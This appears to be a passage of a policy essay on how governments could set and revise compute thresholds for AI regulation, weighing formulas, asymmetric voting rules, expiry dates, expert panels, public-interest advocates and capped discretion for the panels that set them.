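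A formula can also use the wrong unit. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to inference, the computing a model does when people use it. More inference can make a model more capable without further training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training run. A formula would keep adjusting the training-compute threshold every year even if most of the danger came from elsewhere, much as American export controls kept using MTOPS.

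Lobbyists have noticed that what a threshold measures matters as much as the number it is set at. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute as an imperfect proxy for now but asks for an alternative based on capabilities. That may well be a good idea, but it would shift attention to the choice of tests, which developers know more about than anyone else.

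Allowing a panel to depart from the formula limits the damage when the formula goes wrong. It also makes the panel's decisions easier to scrutinise, because each departure has a date, a direction and a published reason. If a panel departs from the formula six times in ten years, always in developers' favour, outsiders can see the pattern. It would be hard to see if the panel set each number by a fresh judgement.

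### Making it harder to loosen than to tighten

A panel could require 40 votes to raise a threshold but only 31 to lower it. The bloc of 12 that wants an increase would then succeed 16% of the time instead of 94%. A bloc of 12 that wanted a decrease would still succeed 94% of the time, so people who want a lower threshold would have more reason to seek seats. Even with no bloc, if each member were equally likely to vote either way, the panel would approve 45% of proposed decreases and under 1% of increases, and the threshold would fall over the years by chance alone.

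American law goes further for household appliances and forbids the Department of Energy to weaken an efficiency standard it has issued. In January 2001 the Clinton administration raised the minimum efficiency of home air conditioners by 30%. The Bush administration tried to reduce the increase to 20%, but a federal appeals court stopped it in 2004. Under such a rule, companies concentrate on the period before a standard is issued, because they can't undo it later. Officials who are unsure may also choose a weaker standard than they otherwise would, because they can't relax one that turns out to be too strict.

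For AI, it is not always clear which changes count as loosening. A panel could keep the threshold at 10^25 operations but stop counting those used for reinforcement learning, which would exempt some models without a vote to raise the number. The stricter voting rule would have to apply to any change that exempts models.

The usual argument for requiring more votes to raise a threshold than to lower it is that missing a dangerous model is worse than covering a harmless one. If a panel already counts one missed dangerous model as equal to covering 20 harmless ones, also requiring a two-thirds vote to raise the threshold counts the same concern twice. The panel will then keep duties on models that it would exempt under its own weighting. An asymmetric rule is easier to defend as protection against a suspected bias among the members, but its supporters should then be able to give evidence of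 that bias.

### Thresholds that expire

An expiry date forces a review of the threshold. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold each year, a threshold that expires after two years can become outdated by at most a factor of nine. The expiry date directly discourages delay, unless those who favor delay would prefer what happens when the threshold expires without a replacement.

Until July 2023, more than 3,000 American sites that held dangerous chemicals above set quantities had to protect them against terrorists. The programme behind this requirement needed renewal, and the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it. In the Senate, Rand Paul objected to passing the extension without a full vote. The programme lapsed, and its inspectors lost their powers.

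If an AI threshold vanished on expiry, anyone who opposed the duties could end them by stalling the revision. If it fell to a tenth of its old value, the companies with the most to lose would press for a revision on time, but they would also have more reason to lobby for a generous one. Falling back on a formula is probably the safest choice, because it gives neither side a large reward for stalling. The EU avoids a lapse by automatically renewing the Commission's power to change the threshold, but this also means nobody has to defend the number when the power's five-year term ends.

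### Experts advise and politicians decide

Erben and colleagues warn that science alone can't settle which models a threshold should cover or when it should change, because the answers depend on what the law is for. A scientific panel could instead report how many dangerous and harmless models each option would cover, and leave the choice to an elected or politically accountable body. This would prevent experts with industry ties from quietly settling the trade-off themselves and politicians from claiming that the science had decided it.

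This arrangement makes the choice of questions more important. At the Scientific Panel's November 2026 meeting, the AI Office presented its priorities for scientific input and invited members to suggest topics for discussion. An opinion members write on their own initiative may have no effect if the AI Office isn't interested. Lobbying also shifts to politicians, including those who want relief for companies in their own country.

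Advising and deciding also overlap. A panel that designs a test for dangerous AI capabilities has to decide how much help with a weapon counts as a failure, which is partly a judgement about acceptable risk.

In both California and the EU, one body advises on the threshold and another decides, so a correct recommendation to change a wrong threshold can be ignored. Requiring the decision-maker to accept the advice or publish its reasons for refusing within, say, six months would leave the political choice with the decision-maker but no longer allow it to ignore the advice.

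### Seats and money for public-interest advocates

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a different check, which they called tripartism, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A public-interest group joins the regulator and the company as a full third party. The group gets all the information the regulator has, a seat at the negotiations, and the same right to take a company to court. They wanted to keep the benefits of cooperation between companies and officials while making corrupt bargains harder, since a company would have to win over two parties instead of one. If the group became too lenient, a rival could compete to replace it.

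Votes alone would be a crude way to apply this to a threshold. Twelve advocates who always opposed an increase would cancel out 12 members who always supported it. The increase would have a 43% chance of passing, close to the 45% without blocs, but only 36 members would be deciding on the evidence. Access to information looks more valuable, because an adviser who has a developer's test results and the opposite bias will publish what the developer leaves out. Developers would resist this access most for the same reason, and an advocate who leaked trade secrets could end their cooperation.

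The EU's Advisory Forum includes public-interest groups, but it can only advise. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the forum elected one co-chair from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe to represent non-commercial views and one from the Portuguese AI company Starkdata to represent commercial views.

Advocates also need money to read the drafts. In California's hearings on energy prices, the regulator can order a utility to pay the costs of a consumer group that has contributed substantially to the decision. The regulator judges whether the contribution was substantial, and payment comes afterwards, which favours established groups that can afford to wait. Those who choose the advocates, and the advocates' other funders, can therefore gain influence. An advocate who is held responsible only for missed dangers may also push for a threshold that covers many harmless models, because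 others bear the cost.

### The case for discretion

All these devices rely on legislators' predictions, which have been poor in AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who considers hard-coded thresholds short-sighted because the link between compute and risk is so uncertain and changes so fast. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports compute thresholds but recommends that regulators be able to revise them quickly, and gives the Commission's power under the AI Act as an example. A body with broad discretion can respond to a new training method in months. It can also change the unit in which a threshold is measured, which a formula can't do.

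Discretion over individual models also helps. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that an alert from the panel can lead the Commission to designate a model. The Commission could therefore designate an efficient and dangerous model trained with 10^24 operations without waiting for a new threshold. This route is slow if there are many such models, and somebody has to discover each one first.

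The economic theory of delegation offers a middle course, which Bengt Holmström first analysed in the 1970s. Take the earlier scale, on which 0 stands for 10^25 operations and 1 for 10^27, and suppose that a legislature hands the decision to a panel that knows the right threshold but always wants it 0.3 higher. As before, the expected squared error is 0.083 with a fixed number in the middle and 0.090 with full discretion. But if the panel may choose anything up to 0.7 (about 2.5 × 10^26 operations), the error falls to 0.054:

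0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.6²/12 = 0.054.

When the right value is below 0.4, the panel sets the threshold 0.3 too high. When it is above 0.4, the panel wants to exceed the cap but has to stop at 0.7, the average of the right values above 0.4. The cap removes the worst errors and otherwise leaves the panel free to use its knowledge.

Legislators who fear bias in both directions could set a floor as well as a ceiling on the threshold. They would have to guess the size of the bias to set either limit, and the right threshold may not stay between them. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability fell threefold each year, the right threshold would fall tenfold in a little over two years. Once it fell below the floor, the body would need the legislature's permission to follow it, and companies that preferred the old limits would lobby legislators to keep them.
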